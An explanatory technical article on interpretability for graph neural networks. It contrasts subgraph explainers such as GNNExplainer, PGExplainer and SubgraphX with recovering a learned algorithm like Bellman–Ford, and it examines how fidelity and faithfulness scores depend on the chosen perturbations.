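# Subgraph explanations of graph neural networks compared with recovering the algorithm they run

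## Graph neural networks and the two questions asked of them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. The nodes might be atoms and the edges chemical bonds, or the nodes might be road junctions and the edges roads. The network keeps a vector of numbers at each node and updates it several times using the vectors of the node's neighbours. It uses the same weights at every node, so one trained network can run on a graph of five nodes or five thousand. GNNs predict the properties of candidate drugs, recommend products and imitate textbook algorithms such as shortest-path search.

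Training a neural network produces a set of weights but no explanation of what they do. One question is which parts of an input a single prediction depended on. A different question is what procedure the network applies to every input. Tools that highlight part of the input graph are used to answer the first question. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to answer the second by studying the network's internal computation, and work in this field has so far concentrated on language models.

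### Message passing

Nodes and edges carry feature vectors, the lists of numbers that the network starts from. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner (2026), in *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction*, describe a typical encoding for molecules. Each atom gets 34 numbers for properties such as its element, charge and number of hydrogens, and each bond gets 10 for properties such as its type and whether it lies in a ring.

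One round of updating is called message passing, and it has three steps. The network computes a message along each edge, combines the messages that arrive at each node, and updates the node's vector with the result:

new h(v) = Update( h(v), Aggregate over neighbours u of Message( h(v), h(u), e(u,v) ) )

Here h(v) is the vector at node v, and e(u,v) holds the features of the edge between u and v. Message and Update are small neural networks whose weights are adjusted in training. Each round is one layer of the network. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) introduced this general form and showed that at least eight earlier models fit it. If the task is to predict something about the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic, a last step pools all the node vectors into one.

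The designer chooses the aggregation. A node can have any number of neighbours, in no particular order, so the operation must give the same result however they are arranged. Sum, mean, minimum and maximum all do, but they keep different information. If a node receives messages of 2, 2 and 5, the sum is 9, the mean 3, the minimum 2 and the maximum 5. If a fourth neighbour sends another 2, the sum rises to 11 and the mean drops to 2.75, but the minimum and maximum don't change. A network therefore needs something like a sum to count neighbours, and a minimum or maximum to pick the best option.

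Each round of message passing carries information across one edge, so after L rounds a node's vector can reflect anything within L steps of that node. An output's receptive field is the part of the input whose messages can reach that output. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a one-layer network running on a long line of nodes. The network's prediction at the end node can depend only on that node and the one next to it, so any edge farther along the line is irrelevant to the prediction, even if an explanation includes it.

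Some designs are not bound by the one-step-per-layer rule. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) lists networks that rewire the graph, pass messages over several hops at once, or add a global token that lets distant nodes communicate. The rule does hold for ordinary message passing, but it sets only the maximum distance information can travel. Information from within that range can still get lost because a node must compress everything it receives into one vector of fixed size, a problem that *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (2020) calls over-squashing.

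### A network layer beside a step of Bellman–Ford

The Bellman–Ford algorithm, which dates from the 1950s, finds the shortest distance from one source node to every other node. Each node stores the best distance found so far. The source starts at 0 and all other nodes start at infinity, or in practice at some number larger than any path in the graph. In each round every node then applies the same rule:

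d(v) = min over neighbours u of [ d(u) + w(u,v) ]

where w(u,v) is the weight, or length, of the edge. Each node has to keep its old value as a candidate, otherwise a good distance could disappear in the next round. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, arrange this by counting every node among its own neighbours, at distance zero. Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, write the old value into the formula as a separate term, which comes to the same thing.

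Now take a GNN layer that aggregates with a minimum:

new h(v) = Update( h(v), min over neighbours u of Message( h(u), w(u,v) ) )

If Message adds its two inputs and Update passes the minimum along unchanged, this layer is a Bellman–Ford step.

A triangle shows how the algorithm works. Let s be the source and a and b the other two nodes, with weight 2 on the edge s–a, 1 on a–b and 5 on s–b. The source starts at distance 0 and the unreached nodes at 1000, the value *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) uses in its experiments. In round one, the distance to a becomes 2, the minimum of its old value of 1000, 0 + 2 through s and 1000 + 1 through b. The distance to b becomes 5, the minimum of 1000, 0 + 5 through s and 1000 + 1 through a. In round two, the path to b through a has length 2 + 1 = 3, because the distance to a is now 2, so the distance to b drops from 5 to 3. A third round would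 change nothing.

| | s | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| After round one | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| After round two | 0 | 2 | 3 |

This example also illustrates the receptive field. Node a is next to b, but the weight on edge s–a cannot affect b until round two, because it has to enter a's value first. A one-layer network that ran this rule would output 5.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, called this fit algorithmic alignment. A GNN already contains the loop over nodes and rounds, so it only has to learn the step inside the loop, whereas a plain network that reads the whole graph at once would have to learn the entire loop. In follow-up work, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, pointed out that if a GNN aggregates by taking a minimum, the learned part of the layer only has to add d(u) and w(u,v), which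 is linear, but if it aggregates by summing, the learned part has to imitate the minimum, which is not linear. They proved, for a simplified kind of training, that a standard two-layer network soon becomes linear along any direction leading away from its training data. A sum-aggregating GNN can therefore fit its training graphs well and still be wrong on distances larger than any in those graphs.

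This makes it easier to read an algorithm out of a trained network, because a candidate procedure exists before the search starts. Its rounds line up with the network's layers, so researchers know what to look for at each node after each layer. Such networks are a natural testbed for mechanistic interpretability, according to He and colleagues. For one setting, Nerem and colleagues proved that a minimum-aggregating GNN must carry out Bellman–Ford on graphs of any size if it comes close enough to the lowest possible loss on a small, specially chosen set of graphs, where the loss includes a penalty for every nonzero weight. The network's error is proportional to how far its loss is above that minimum.

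The guarantee does not extend to GNNs in general. A similarity between a layer and a step of an algorithm shows that a network could run the algorithm, but training may still produce a network that does something else. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) also observes that the original argument demonstrated this similarity only for Bellman–Ford, and that many other algorithmic tasks needed careful changes to the network.

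### Which parts of this input mattered?

Suppose a trained GNN receives the triangle and outputs 3 at node b. An instance-level explainer, such as GNNExplainer or PGExplainer, scores the nodes, edges or features of this input by their influence on this prediction. The part it marks as important is the explanation subgraph, and the rest is the complement. For a network that runs Bellman–Ford, the natural explanation subgraph is the path from s through a to b, and the complement is the edge s–b. Self-explainable GNNs produce the subgraph as part of the prediction. An extractor selects the subgraph, and a classifier predicts from it.

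An explanation subgraph is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes. Deleting the edge s–b, for example, leaves the output at 3. The subgraph is necessary if changing it changes the prediction, as when deleting s–a or a–b raises the output to 5. An explanation is faithful if it is both sufficient and necessary for the model's own prediction.

Whether an explanation passes depends on which changes count. In the strict version that Azzolin and colleagues define, no change to the complement may affect the output, and every change to the explanation must. The path through a fails both conditions. Lowering the weight of s–b, which is in the complement, from 5 to 1 reduces the output to 1. Raising s–a by a half and lowering a–b by a half changes the explanation but leaves the output at 3. Practical tests avoid this problem by using a set of changes chosen in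 advance, usually deletions of edges or features.

*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people expect the answer to depend on, from fidelity to the model's own prediction. A network that only counts a node and its neighbours would also output 3 at b. An explanation of that network that highlighted the path from s through a to b would seem plausible to anyone who knows about shortest paths, but it would be unfaithful, because deleting s–a doesn't change the output at b, while deleting s–b, which the explanation leaves out, changes it to 2.

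People who ask the first question usually have a single case to explain. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner describe a medicinal chemist whose model has predicted that a molecule is active against a disease target. The chemist wants to know which parts of the molecule led the model to that prediction, in order to decide which to keep or replace. A heatmap that ranks individual atoms, such as carbon 14 above carbon 12, doesn't help much with that decision. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner therefore feed the network a graph whose nodes are whole chemical fragments and check how often the top-scoring fragment belongs to a type that published studies link to activity. With a gradient-based scoring method, it did so at 1.5 times the chance rate for one enzyme and 3.2 times for PTR1, an enzyme from the parasite that causes sleeping sickness.

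That measures plausibility, and the PTR1 result is a good reason to be careful with it. The highlighted fragments made chemical sense, even though none of the PTR1 networks beat a constant guess in squared error on the 25 held-out test molecules.

### What procedure produced the answer?

A researcher who trained a network on small graphs and wants to use it on large ones has a different problem. Veličković and colleagues trained several GNNs on graphs of 20 nodes to imitate Bellman–Ford step by step, then scored how often each network named the correct previous node on a shortest path. On new graphs of 20 nodes, a network with maximum aggregation scored 97.1% and one with mean aggregation 93.8%, averaged over all steps. On graphs of 100 nodes the first still scored 90.9%, and the second had dropped to 44.2%. (A maximum serves as well as a minimum here, as *Latent Space Representations of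 Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) explains, because the network can flip the signs of the messages before and after aggregating.)

Accuracy on small graphs gave little warning of that collapse. Testing on larger graphs revealed it, but such a test covers only the graphs it includes. He and colleagues train on graphs of at most 6 nodes and test on graphs of up to 200, so someone with a road network of a million junctions would still have to extrapolate. The learned algorithm is the procedure the trained network carries out, stated for all inputs in a given range. Knowing it would settle whether the network works on larger graphs within that range.

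A single output cannot identify the algorithm a network runs. The counting network and the Bellman–Ford network agree at b on the original triangle, but if the weight of a–b increases from 1 to 4, the Bellman–Ford network gives 5 and the counting network still gives 3. A claim about the algorithm must also specify the range of inputs for which it holds. A two-layer network that runs the Bellman–Ford rule perfectly finds the shortest route of at most two edges, which may not be the shortest route overall on a larger graph. And if the true distance to a node were 1200, the network would output its starting value of 1000 because that is smaller.

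More evidence comes from the trace, the sequence of intermediate values that an algorithm produces on one input. The table above is the trace for the triangle, with b going from 1000 to 5 to 3. A researcher can look for those values inside the network after each layer, but they may not appear in their textbook form. Nerem and colleagues show that even a tiny GNN with five adjustable numbers can implement the same step in many ways. One version multiplies every distance by 10 when it computes messages and divides by 10 afterwards, so the smallest message at b in round two is 30, but the output is still 3. A network's match to the intended algorithm is how closely its internal steps follow the textbook algorithm it was trained on. Some papers also call this faithfulness, but it compares a network with an algorithm, whereas the faithfulness of an explanation compares a subgraph with a network's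 prediction.

The last term, circuit, means a small set of the network's own neurons and weights, shared across inputs, that reproduces a behaviour. In the simplest network for the triangle, the circuit would be a neuron that adds a neighbour's value to an edge weight, together with the connections that carry the minimum onward. On a single input, that neuron has a separate activation for each of s, a and b. Because they want a circuit that holds for all graphs, He and colleagues keep one copy of each neuron, whatever the size of the graph. An explanation subgraph, by contrast, is a piece of one particular input. Deleting the edge a–b removes the path through a, but the circuit remains and now returns 5.

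## Producing a subgraph explanation with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer

Someone who wants to know which parts of an input mattered to a GNN's prediction is likely to start with GNNExplainer or PGExplainer. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) presented *GNNExplainer* as the first general method for explaining the predictions of any GNN. PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, gives the same kind of explanation with much less computation per prediction. Researchers still use both as baselines, for example in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026).

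Both methods look for a small subgraph that is sufficient for the network's original prediction. GNNExplainer searches from scratch for each prediction, while PGExplainer trains a second, much smaller network to pick the edges and then reuses it. For example, the MUTAG dataset contains 4,337 molecules, each labeled by whether it causes mutations in a bacterium. Suppose a GNN has classified a molecule with 20 bonds as mutagenic, and a chemist wants to know which bonds led to that classification.

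### What GNNExplainer optimises

Ying and colleagues define the importance of a subgraph by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

Here Y is the predicted class, G_S is the candidate subgraph and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) depends only on the trained network and the original molecule, which stay fixed during the search, so the best subgraph is the one with the lowest conditional entropy, H(Y | G = G_S). If the network, given only the subgraph, assigns each of two classes a probability of 50%, the conditional entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it assigns them 95% and 5%, the entropy is 0.20 nats.

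Entropy is equally low whether the network is 95% sure of the class being explained or 95% sure of the opposite class. The version that Ying and colleagues run avoids this problem by minimising the cross-entropy −log P(y | G_S), where y is the class to explain. If y is "mutagenic", a subgraph that gives it a probability of 95% scores 0.05, and one that gives it 5% scores 3.00. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the mutual-information version captures sufficiency. The cross-entropy version does too, but it doesn't check necessity.

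### From a choice of edges to a mask

A molecule with 20 bonds has about a million possible subsets of bonds, and every extra bond doubles the number. GNNExplainer avoids trying them all by making the choice continuous. It gives each edge an adjustable number, called a logit, and the sigmoid function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) turns this into a mask value between 0 and 1. The GNN then runs on the whole graph with every edge multiplied by its mask value. A value of 1 leaves the edge unchanged, 0 removes its effect, and 0.5 halves its strength. The output changes smoothly with the mask, so gradient descent can adjust the logits while the GNN's weights stay fixed.

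Ying and colleagues justify this with a probabilistic argument. If each edge appears independently, with a probability equal to its mask value, the goal is to minimise the average uncertainty over all possible random subgraphs. GNNExplainer instead runs the network once, on the average graph. A standard inequality would justify that shortcut if the network were convex. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks aren't convex, but defend the shortcut on the grounds that it often works in practice.

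The network also has to run on fractional edges. Vu and Thai (2020) complained in *PGM-Explainer* that most GNN libraries of the time did not allow this. Where the software does allow it, the effect depends on how the network aggregates messages. In a network that sums its messages, multiplying one of them by 0.1 makes it weaker. In the Bellman–Ford network from the triangle example, the message along s–b is 5, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives 0.5, which becomes the minimum, so masking the edge would turn it into a shortcut. A network that takes the minimum needs a different kind of mask, such as one that raises unwanted messages toward the starting value of 1000.

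GNNExplainer can learn a mask over node features at the same time. It replaces masked features with values sampled from the data instead of zeros, because zero may be informative.

### The penalties, worked for three edges

Nothing so far discourages a mask that keeps every harmless edge, or one that leaves every edge at 0.6. GNNExplainer adds two penalties to deal with this:

loss = −log P(y | masked graph) + α × (sum of mask values) + β × (entropy of mask values)

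The size penalty, with coefficient α, favours small explanations. The entropy penalty, with coefficient β, favours mask values close to 0 or 1. For an edge with mask value p, the entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Take a graph with three edges whose logits have reached 2, 0 and −2:

| Logit | Mask value | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.365 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
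| −2 | 0.12 | 0.365 |
| Total | 1.50 | 1.42 |

About half of the entropy comes from the one undecided edge. Moving its mask value to either 0.88 or 0.12 lowers the total entropy to 1.10, so the entropy penalty encourages a decision but doesn't affect which one. The size term is 1.88 if the edge stays and 1.12 if it goes. Ying and colleagues set α to 0.005, so keeping the edge adds 0.0038 to the loss. The edge is worth keeping if it raises the predicted probability of "mutagenic" by more than about 0.4% of its current value.

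*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He et al., 2025) explains how the penalties act during the search. The mask values start at 0.5 on average, where the slope of the entropy penalty is zero, so the first step depends on the prediction and the size penalty. Once an edge's mask value moves away from 0.5, the entropy penalty pushes it further in the same direction.

After 100 to 300 steps, the mask still contains fractions, so GNNExplainer drops every edge below a threshold. It uses the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least the size the user asked for. It then keeps the connected piece containing the node being explained, or the largest connected piece if the prediction is about a whole graph. On a MUTAG molecule, Ying and colleagues obtained a carbon ring together with NH2 and NO2 groups, which chemists know to be mutagenic.

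### PGExplainer trains one edge-scorer for many graphs

GNNExplainer learns one logit per edge of a single graph, so it has to repeat this optimisation for every prediction, which becomes slow for thousands of molecules. PGExplainer, by Luo and colleagues, keeps the objective but learns the weights of a small neural network that computes the logit of any edge in any graph.

The procedure starts by running the trained GNN on a molecule and recording the final vector z at each atom. For each bond, the small network reads the vectors of the two atoms that it joins and outputs a score:

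ω(i,j) = MLP( z(i), z(j) )

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, it has one hidden layer of 64 neurons. When the prediction is for one node v rather than a whole graph, the MLP also takes z(v) as input, because an edge can matter for one node's prediction but not for another's.

PGExplainer then turns the scores into a random graph. For each edge it draws a number ε between 0 and 1 and computes an edge weight:

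weight(i,j) = σ( (log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω(i,j)) / τ )

The number τ is the temperature. As τ approaches 0, every weight approaches either 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is σ(ω), so an edge with a score of 2 would be present in 88% of the samples. Binary sampling has no useful gradient, so PGExplainer uses a higher temperature, where the weight changes smoothly with the score. If the edge with a score of 2 draws ε = 0.5, its weight is almost 1 at τ = 0.1 but only 0.73 at τ = 2. Luo and colleagues lower the temperature from 5 to 2 during training and report that relatively high temperatures work well, so the sampled weights are far from binary.

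The GNN, with its weights frozen, runs on the sampled graph. PGExplainer computes the cross-entropy between the new prediction and the original one, adds the size and entropy penalties with coefficients of 0.05 and 1, and uses the gradient to update the small network. It does this for all the training molecules together, over 30 passes. In tests with 1 to 30 training instances, Luo and colleagues found that more instances made the explanations match the known patterns better and vary less between runs.

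To explain a new molecule, PGExplainer runs the GNN once and scores each bond, and the highest-scoring bonds form the explanation. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) timed both methods on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each. GNNExplainer took 16.2 seconds per molecule. PGExplainer took 362 seconds to train and then 0.02 seconds per molecule, so it takes less total time for 23 or more molecules.

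### Why shared training does not yield a procedure

PGExplainer uses one set of weights to explain every instance, which Luo and colleagues say gives a global understanding of a GNN. But the user still receives a score for each bond in a molecule, and so a separate subgraph for each molecule. Chemists may notice that NO2 groups keep appearing in these subgraphs. This is useful for learning what the network responds to, but it doesn't explain how the network computes its answer.

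The shared weights don't fill that gap, because they map a pair of GNN vectors to a score without describing how message passing produced those vectors. Even if PGExplainer learned to mark the shortest path in every graph for a network like the one in the triangle example, the marked paths would not show that the network adds edge weights along a route and takes a minimum at each node. A user who wanted to know the rule inside PGExplainer itself would have to interpret a second neural network.

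The shared scorer is also limited in what it can express. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proves that PGExplainer is local, meaning its score for an edge depends only on the part of the graph within a fixed number of steps of that edge. If a large molecule contains two NO2 groups that have identical surroundings and are far enough apart, their corresponding bonds must get identical scores. PGExplainer therefore cannot mark only one of the groups, even if either would be enough for the prediction.

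To explain a class rather than a single instance, Ying and colleagues align the explanations of several instances of the class with a reference explanation and take the median, which gives a prototype graph. On MUTAG, the prototype contained the NO2 group. Because a prototype summarises recurring subgraphs, it too describes a pattern in the inputs rather than the computation.

### SubgraphX scores connected subgraphs directly

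GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score edges separately and then assemble a subgraph. SubgraphX, which Yuan and colleagues introduced, searches only over connected subgraphs. It starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time, keeping the largest connected piece, until the subgraph is small enough. It repeats this 20 times, using Monte Carlo tree search to favor removals that have led to high scores. A subgraph's score is an estimate of its Shapley value, which in game theory is a player's share of a payoff earned jointly. SubgraphX treats the subgraph as one player. The other players are the nodes within as many steps of it as the GNN has layers. SubgraphX draws 100 random groups of those nodes, measures how much the predicted probability rises when the subgraph joins each group, and averages the results, setting the features of absent nodes to zero. The score therefore accounts for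 interactions, such as a ring that might matter only when a certain group is attached to it. SubgraphX took 77.8 seconds per molecule in the timing test above. Removing the parts it marked changed the prediction by 0.55 on average, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. Connected subgraphs are easier to read, but SubgraphX cannot mark two distant groups without also marking a chain of atoms between them.

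### The choices left to the user

All of these methods require the user to choose how large an explanation should be. According to *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark built on power-grid data, an explanation that is too small leaves out edges the prediction needs and so isn't sufficient, while one that is too large contains irrelevant edges and so isn't necessary. In *Controllable GNN Explanations*, raising the size limit from 6 to 12 increased GNNExplainer's fidelity score on MUTAG from 0.218 to 0.322. Comparing two explainers therefore means little unless their explanations are the same size. Setting the size by an automatic rule can produce very inaccurate explanations. When *BAGEL* (2022) cut GNNExplainer's mask at the mean value on Cora, a citation network of scientific papers, the explanations had an average size of 108 and contained everything they should have, but only 11% of what they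 contained was correct.

Poorly chosen penalties are visible in the mask before any cutting. If α is too high, all the values move toward 0, and if β is too low, many stay near 0.5. Settings that suit small graphs may not suit large ones. In the common software version that He and Mishne analyse, the size term is a sum over edges but the entropy term is an average. With coefficients of 0.005 and 1, the three-edge mask above has a size penalty of 0.0075 and an entropy penalty of 0.47. A graph with 3,000 edges in the same proportions has the same entropy penalty but a size penalty of 7.5, which can easily outweigh the prediction term.

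Mask values near 0.5 can also mean the search stopped too early. Adam, the optimiser Ying and colleagues use, moves each logit by roughly the learning rate at each step. At their reported rate of 0.001, 300 steps can move a mask value from 0.50 to only about 0.57. He and Mishne used a rate of 0.5 in one experiment to make sure the mask had converged.

GNNExplainer starts from a random mask, so its explanation also depends on the random seed. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) ran it three times on the same GNN with the explanation size fixed at 10 edges and measured the overlap between runs as the number of shared edges divided by the number that appeared in either run. The overlap was around 0.5, which means two explanations of ten edges shared only six or seven. A user who runs the explainer once can't see this variation. Running it several times and keeping the edges that recur is an easy precaution,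 although agreement between runs doesn't make an explanation correct.

Users also choose which class to explain, and the choice matters most when the network is wrong. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a negative sentence that a GNN classified as positive. Explaining the class "positive" highlighted the words "truly going to inspire", which helps to account for the mistake. Explaining the true class, "negative", would have meant looking for evidence for a class the network did not predict. Ying and colleagues allow either choice, but a user who passes in the true label by default will get the wrong kind of explanation whenever the network misclassifies a graph. One warning sign is that the network predicts a different class for the explanation alone than for the full graph.

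The last choice is between a soft mask, whose values range from 0 to 1, and a hard mask, whose values are all 0 or 1. GNNExplainer optimises the soft mask, so the hard subgraph shown to the user may not produce the same prediction. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls a related risk "introduced evidence", meaning that the fractional values can themselves carry information that was not in the original graph. A hard mask can also be applied in two ways. The software can set the weights of unwanted edges to zero and keep every node, or it can delete those edges along with any nodes left without edges. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) ranked explainers by a faithfulness score under both treatments, and the top three differed between them on five of six datasets.

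### GNNExplainer and the sign of the edge gradient

He and Mishne asked whether GNNExplainer's long optimisation finds anything that a much simpler calculation, the edge gradient, would miss. The edge gradient is the rate at which the network's output changes as the weight of one edge changes, and a single backward pass computes it for every edge.

He and Mishne start with a GNN that has one linear layer, sums its messages and chooses between two classes. The output at a node is the sum of its neighbours' contributions, and a sigmoid turns that sum into the probability of the predicted class. If the contributions are 3, 0.1 and −2, their sum is 1.1 and the predicted class gets a probability of 75%. Dropping the third edge raises the sum to 3.1 and the probability to 96%, while dropping either of the others lowers the probability. They prove that in this setting the mutual information is highest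 when the explanation contains exactly the edges with positive contributions.

GNNExplainer keeps evidence for a prediction and drops evidence against it. Without penalties, an edge that contributes 3 to the prediction and an edge that contributes 0.1 both get a mask value of 1, while an edge that contributes −2 gets 0. An irrelevant edge gets no gradient from the prediction, but the size penalty pushes its mask value to 0 too, so a user cannot tell strong evidence against the prediction from no evidence. The network also assigns the prediction a higher probability on the masked graph than on the original input.

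For deeper networks the result is conditional. The best mask value for an edge is 1 if raising its weight anywhere between 0 and 1 always raises the output, and 0 if doing so always lowers the output. The proof covers two-class predictions and treats one edge at a time, so it does not capture edges that matter only in combination.

He and Mishne first tested this on graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 were blue and the rest were grey. A one-layer linear GNN learned to predict perfectly whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. They compared GNNExplainer's mask with a list that gave 1 to every edge with a clearly positive gradient and 0 to the others. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional, was 0.998. They then had GNNExplainer explain the opposite class, which made it keep the negative evidence. Subtracting that mask from the original gave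 a similarity of 0.974 with the edge gradients themselves, so running GNNExplainer once for each class is a practical way to recover the evidence it normally leaves out.

The match was looser on a harder task, finding the length of the shortest path from an infected node to a target. A four-layer network was again perfectly accurate on the test graph, but the similarity between GNNExplainer's mask and the positive gradients was 0.85. He and Mishne also trained three common types of GNN, with one to five layers, on eight real datasets, and checked how often the condition held by moving each edge weight from 1 to 0 in small steps. Only a small percentage of gradients changed sign when the task was to classify nodes, but almost all did when it was to classify whole graphs.

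We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about a case like the mutagenic molecule, although He and Mishne found similarities between the masks and the positive gradients on graph-classification datasets. They suggest this is partly because the penalties push mask values toward 0 or 1. For node predictions, a user can first compute the edge gradients, with very little computation, and check whether GNNExplainer's mask adds any information beyond their signs. The mask largely discards the sizes of the gradients, and He and Mishne think this may be why plain gradients have outperformed GNNExplainer on some real datasets.

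## Measuring whether a subgraph explanation is faithful

Suppose GNNExplainer has marked five of a molecule's 20 bonds. To find out whether the network's prediction depends on them, a chemist can change the molecule, run the network again and see how far the prediction moves. If the marked bonds are sufficient for the prediction, changing the other 15 should have little effect. If the marked bonds are necessary, changing them should have a large effect. Researchers have built several scores on this idea, which differ in which changes they make and how they measure the effect.

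### The fidelity scores

Let G be the input graph, R the explanation subgraph, C its complement and ŷ the class the network predicts from G. The two basic scores are:

Fid− = | p(ŷ | G) − p(ŷ | R) |

Fid+ = | p(ŷ | G) − p(ŷ | C) |

Fid− tests whether the explanation is sufficient by measuring how far the predicted probability drops when everything else is deleted, so lower is better. Fid+ measures the drop when the explanation itself is deleted. This tests whether it is necessary, so higher is better. If the network gives "mutagenic" a probability of 95% on the whole molecule, 90% on the marked bonds alone and 30% on the molecule without them, Fid− is 0.05 and Fid+ is 0.65. Researchers usually average the scores over many graphs.

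Published definitions vary, so it is worth checking them before comparing numbers. Some leave out the absolute value. Amara and colleagues also list versions that only record whether the predicted class is correct, so a fall from 95% to 60% counts as no change. The names also vary. The *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* documentation for PyTorch Geometric, a common GNN library, uses plus and minus as above, but *QGShap* (2025) uses Fid+ for the test that keeps only the important nodes.

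Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, proposed gentler versions that delete only a random part of the graph:

RFid− = average of | p(ŷ | G) − p(ŷ | R plus a random part of C) |

RFid+ = average of | p(ŷ | G) − p(ŷ | G minus a random part of R) |

RFid+ deletes each edge in the explanation with probability α₁, and RFid− keeps each edge outside the explanation with probability α₂. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the original Fid+ and Fid− scores. Zheng and colleagues set α₁ to 0.1 and α₂ to 0.9 in their experiments, so a typical draw deletes about a tenth of the eligible edges.

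Unfaithfulness (Unf) compares the probabilities of all the classes, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

Unf = sum over classes y of p(y | G) × log( p(y | G) / p(y | G′) )

Here G′ is the input with every feature outside the explanation set to zero. The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. Despite its name, Unf tests only sufficiency.

### One template for all of them

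Azzolin and colleagues showed that all these scores are special cases of two formulas:

Suf(R) = average of d(G, G′) over altered graphs G′ that still contain R

Nec(R) = average of d(G, G′) over altered graphs G′ that still contain C

The function d measures how much the network's output differs between G and G′. The user must also choose a probability distribution over the altered graphs, which sets the changes the test allows and how often each occurs. For Fid−, the distribution contains only the graph with the whole complement deleted. For RFid−, it contains every graph that random deletions from the complement can produce.

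A good explanation has a low Suf and a high Nec. Azzolin and colleagues convert them to S = exp(−Suf) and N = 1 − exp(−Nec), which both run from 0 to 1 with higher values better, and define faithfulness as their harmonic mean:

Faith = 2 × S × N / (S + N)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a very high score on one test can't make up for a low score on the other.

The triangle from the shortest-path example puts numbers on how much the choice of changes matters. The explanation for the output of 3 at node b is again the path s–a, a–b. The output is a distance rather than a probability, so let d be the absolute change in that distance. Deleting either path edge raises the output to 5, so Nec is 2 and N is 0.86. For sufficiency, the only edge to change is s–b:

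| Change to s–b | Output at b | Suf | S | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Lower its weight to 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Either, with equal probability | 3 or 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

The network, input and explanation are the same in every row. Reporting only "faithfulness 0.93" leaves out that the test never made the direct road shorter.

### How far two scores can disagree

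Azzolin and colleagues proved that, for some networks and inputs, an explanation can score perfectly under one distribution of changes and as badly as possible under another. The proof starts with an explanation that passes every change in the first distribution. If any other graph contains the explanation but gets a completely different prediction, a second distribution can put all its weight on that graph, giving the explanation the worst possible score. They warn that a bank required to certify its explanations could choose a distribution that makes them score well and not disclose it.

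The choice of d can also matter. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and after a change gives them 50%, 0% and 50%. If we are explaining the first class, the difference in likelihood is 0, but the KL divergence is infinite.

To see whether this affects real comparisons, Azzolin and colleagues used Motif2, a dataset of 24,000 artificial graphs. Each graph joins a base, such as a ladder or a tree, to a small pattern called a motif, and the motif determines the class. They tested LECI, GSAT and CIGA, three GNNs that select a subgraph and predict from it. One distribution replaced the complement with the complement of another graph and also deleted random edges. The other only deleted edges. They used both on graphs with the kinds of base seen in training and on graphs with a new kind of base. The table gives normalised sufficiency as a percentage:

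| | Familiar bases, replace and delete | Familiar bases, delete only | New bases, replace and delete | New bases, delete only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| GSAT | 78 | 84 | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | 85 | 86 |

Changing the type of perturbation swaps first and second place on both kinds of graph. The gaps between first and second are only a few points, and the scores varied by up to 9 points between training runs, so the swaps are weak evidence on their own. CIGA's rise from last to first on the new bases is much larger, but the graphs being explained also differ there. On a third dataset, made from coloured handwritten digits, the ranking was the same in all four conditions. The proof shows that rankings can change, but not how often they will.

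*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) points out that even "delete an edge" is ambiguous. The software can remove the edge and recompute everything that depends on it, or it can leave the edge in place and set its message to zero. If a node averages three messages, removing two of the edges raises the remaining message's share from a third to the whole, while setting those two messages to zero leaves its share at a third. The two operations always give the same result in a network that simply sums its messages. They give different results in the triangle, because a message of zero along s–b acts as a shortcut, just as a small mask value did, and makes the output 0 instead of 3.

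Di Mauro and colleagues tested this on networks that scale messages by the number of neighbours or by learned attention weights. They built one ranking of edges for each definition of deletion, then scored both rankings under both definitions. In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and network, the gap between the two rankings depended on which definition the test used. In nine of them, each ranking scored higher under the definition it was built with. Part of an explainer's advantage in a benchmark may therefore come from deleting edges the same way the benchmark does.

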